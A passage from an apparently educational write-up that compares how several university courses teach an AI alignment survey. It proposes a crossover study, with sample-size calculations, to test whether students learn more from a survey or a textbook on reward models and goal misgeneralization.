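| Debate | Princeton | Students debate one open problem and whether it deserves a researcher's time, or whether a method belongs in the survey's category for it. |
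| Shared comments on the text | Harvard | Each student marks one sentence that assumes something the course has not covered. |
| Quiz in class | UMass Amherst | Students sort a new example into the paper's categories and give a reason. |
| Reading during the meeting | BAIST | Students read an excerpt of no more than 4,000 words and use the rest of the hour for a worked example. |

The debate about a single open problem is probably the best choice for a class that meets only once. It needs at most two or three pages of reading, and students can disagree without knowing how the research turned out.

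### A study comparing a survey with a textbook

None of these courses compared a survey with a textbook. Student ratings from such a comparison could not establish which students learned more from, as the chatbot experiment with English schoolchildren showed. A test of learning would be better, and a university could run one in about two weeks.

The study needs two topics that students can learn in either order, such as reward models and goal misgeneralization. For each topic, the researchers choose one passage from *AI Alignment* and one from a textbook. They then randomly assign students to two groups.

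| | Reward models | Goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Survey | Textbook |
| Group 2 | Textbook | Survey |

This is called a *crossover design*. Every student reads both kinds of text, so a group that happens to contain stronger students has them reading the survey on one topic and the textbook on the other. It is also fairer to the students, since nobody gets only the worse text. The study would run as follows:

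1. All students take the diagnostic quiz and a few questions on the two topics. The researchers pair students with similar scores and put one of each pair in each group at random.
2. Students get 50 minutes for each topic. The time must be equal, not the number of words, because a textbook spends more words on each idea. They can take notes but can't use a chatbot.
3. They take a test immediately afterwards, without the texts or their notes.
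4. Two weeks later, they take a second test with different questions of the same kinds.

Half of the questions would require explanations. For example, if a reward model gives two answers rewards of 3 and 2, what happens to its prediction when somebody adds 10 to both, and why? The other half would test transfer, the use of an idea in a new setting. Students might explain how a film website could turn its users' choices between pairs of films into a score for each film, and what the scores would not show. Every question must be answerable from either text, and graders should not know which text a student read.

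A few extra questions should test what a survey is supposed to teach well, such as naming two alternatives to RLHF and explaining how they differ from it. The researchers should report scores on these questions separately. If students who read the textbook do better on transfer and students who read the survey do better on alternatives, a combined score could hide both results.

#### How many students it would take

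Researchers often call a difference of half a standard deviation moderate. On a 30-point test with a standard deviation of 6 points, that is 3 points. A study should have a good chance, usually 80%, of detecting such a difference at the conventional 5% significance level.

In the simplest design, each student reads only one text. The number of students needed in each group is then about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² = 63.

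The 0.5 is the size of the difference, the 1.96 comes from the significance level, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detecting that difference. A small correction for estimating the standard deviation raises the answer to 64 students per group, so the study needs 128 students.

Testing prior knowledge lowers the number of students required, because researchers can adjust for differences that existed before the reading. If the correlation between the first and last tests is 0.534, as in the research by Simonsmeier and her co-authors, the number falls by about 29%. The crossover design needs even fewer students, because it compares each student's two scores. The table uses a correlation of 0.5 between those scores and allows for a fifth of students missing the second test.

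| Design | Students who must finish | Students to recruit |
|---|---|---|
| One text each | 128 | 160 |
| One text each, with a test of prior knowledge | 92 | 115 |
| Crossover | 34 | 43 |

A class the size of Harvard's could therefore run the crossover study, but neither of the other two. A study in which 65 students each read one text, with no test of prior knowledge, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Harvard's course is running again in autumn 2026, and the blog *ML Theory seminar* (2026) is publishing students' notes on each lecture. UMass Amherst has scheduled its course again for the same term.

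Many of those students can already follow research papers, so they would not be ideal participants. Undergraduates halfway through a first ML course would be closer to the readers this choice matters for. The researchers could also check whether the better text depends on a reader's prior knowledge, as research on expertise reversal suggests it might. They would need far more than 43 students for this, because they would be testing whether one difference is larger than another.

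The study would compare only two pairs of passages, rather than surveys and textbooks in general. If students did better with a textbook passage because it had a better example, a survey with a handout from the teacher might work equally well. A third condition could test this by giving some students the survey passage and one page with the missing steps and a worked example. That comparison would be the most useful one for a teacher who has already chosen a survey, because writing a page takes an afternoon, while changing the reading list may take a year.
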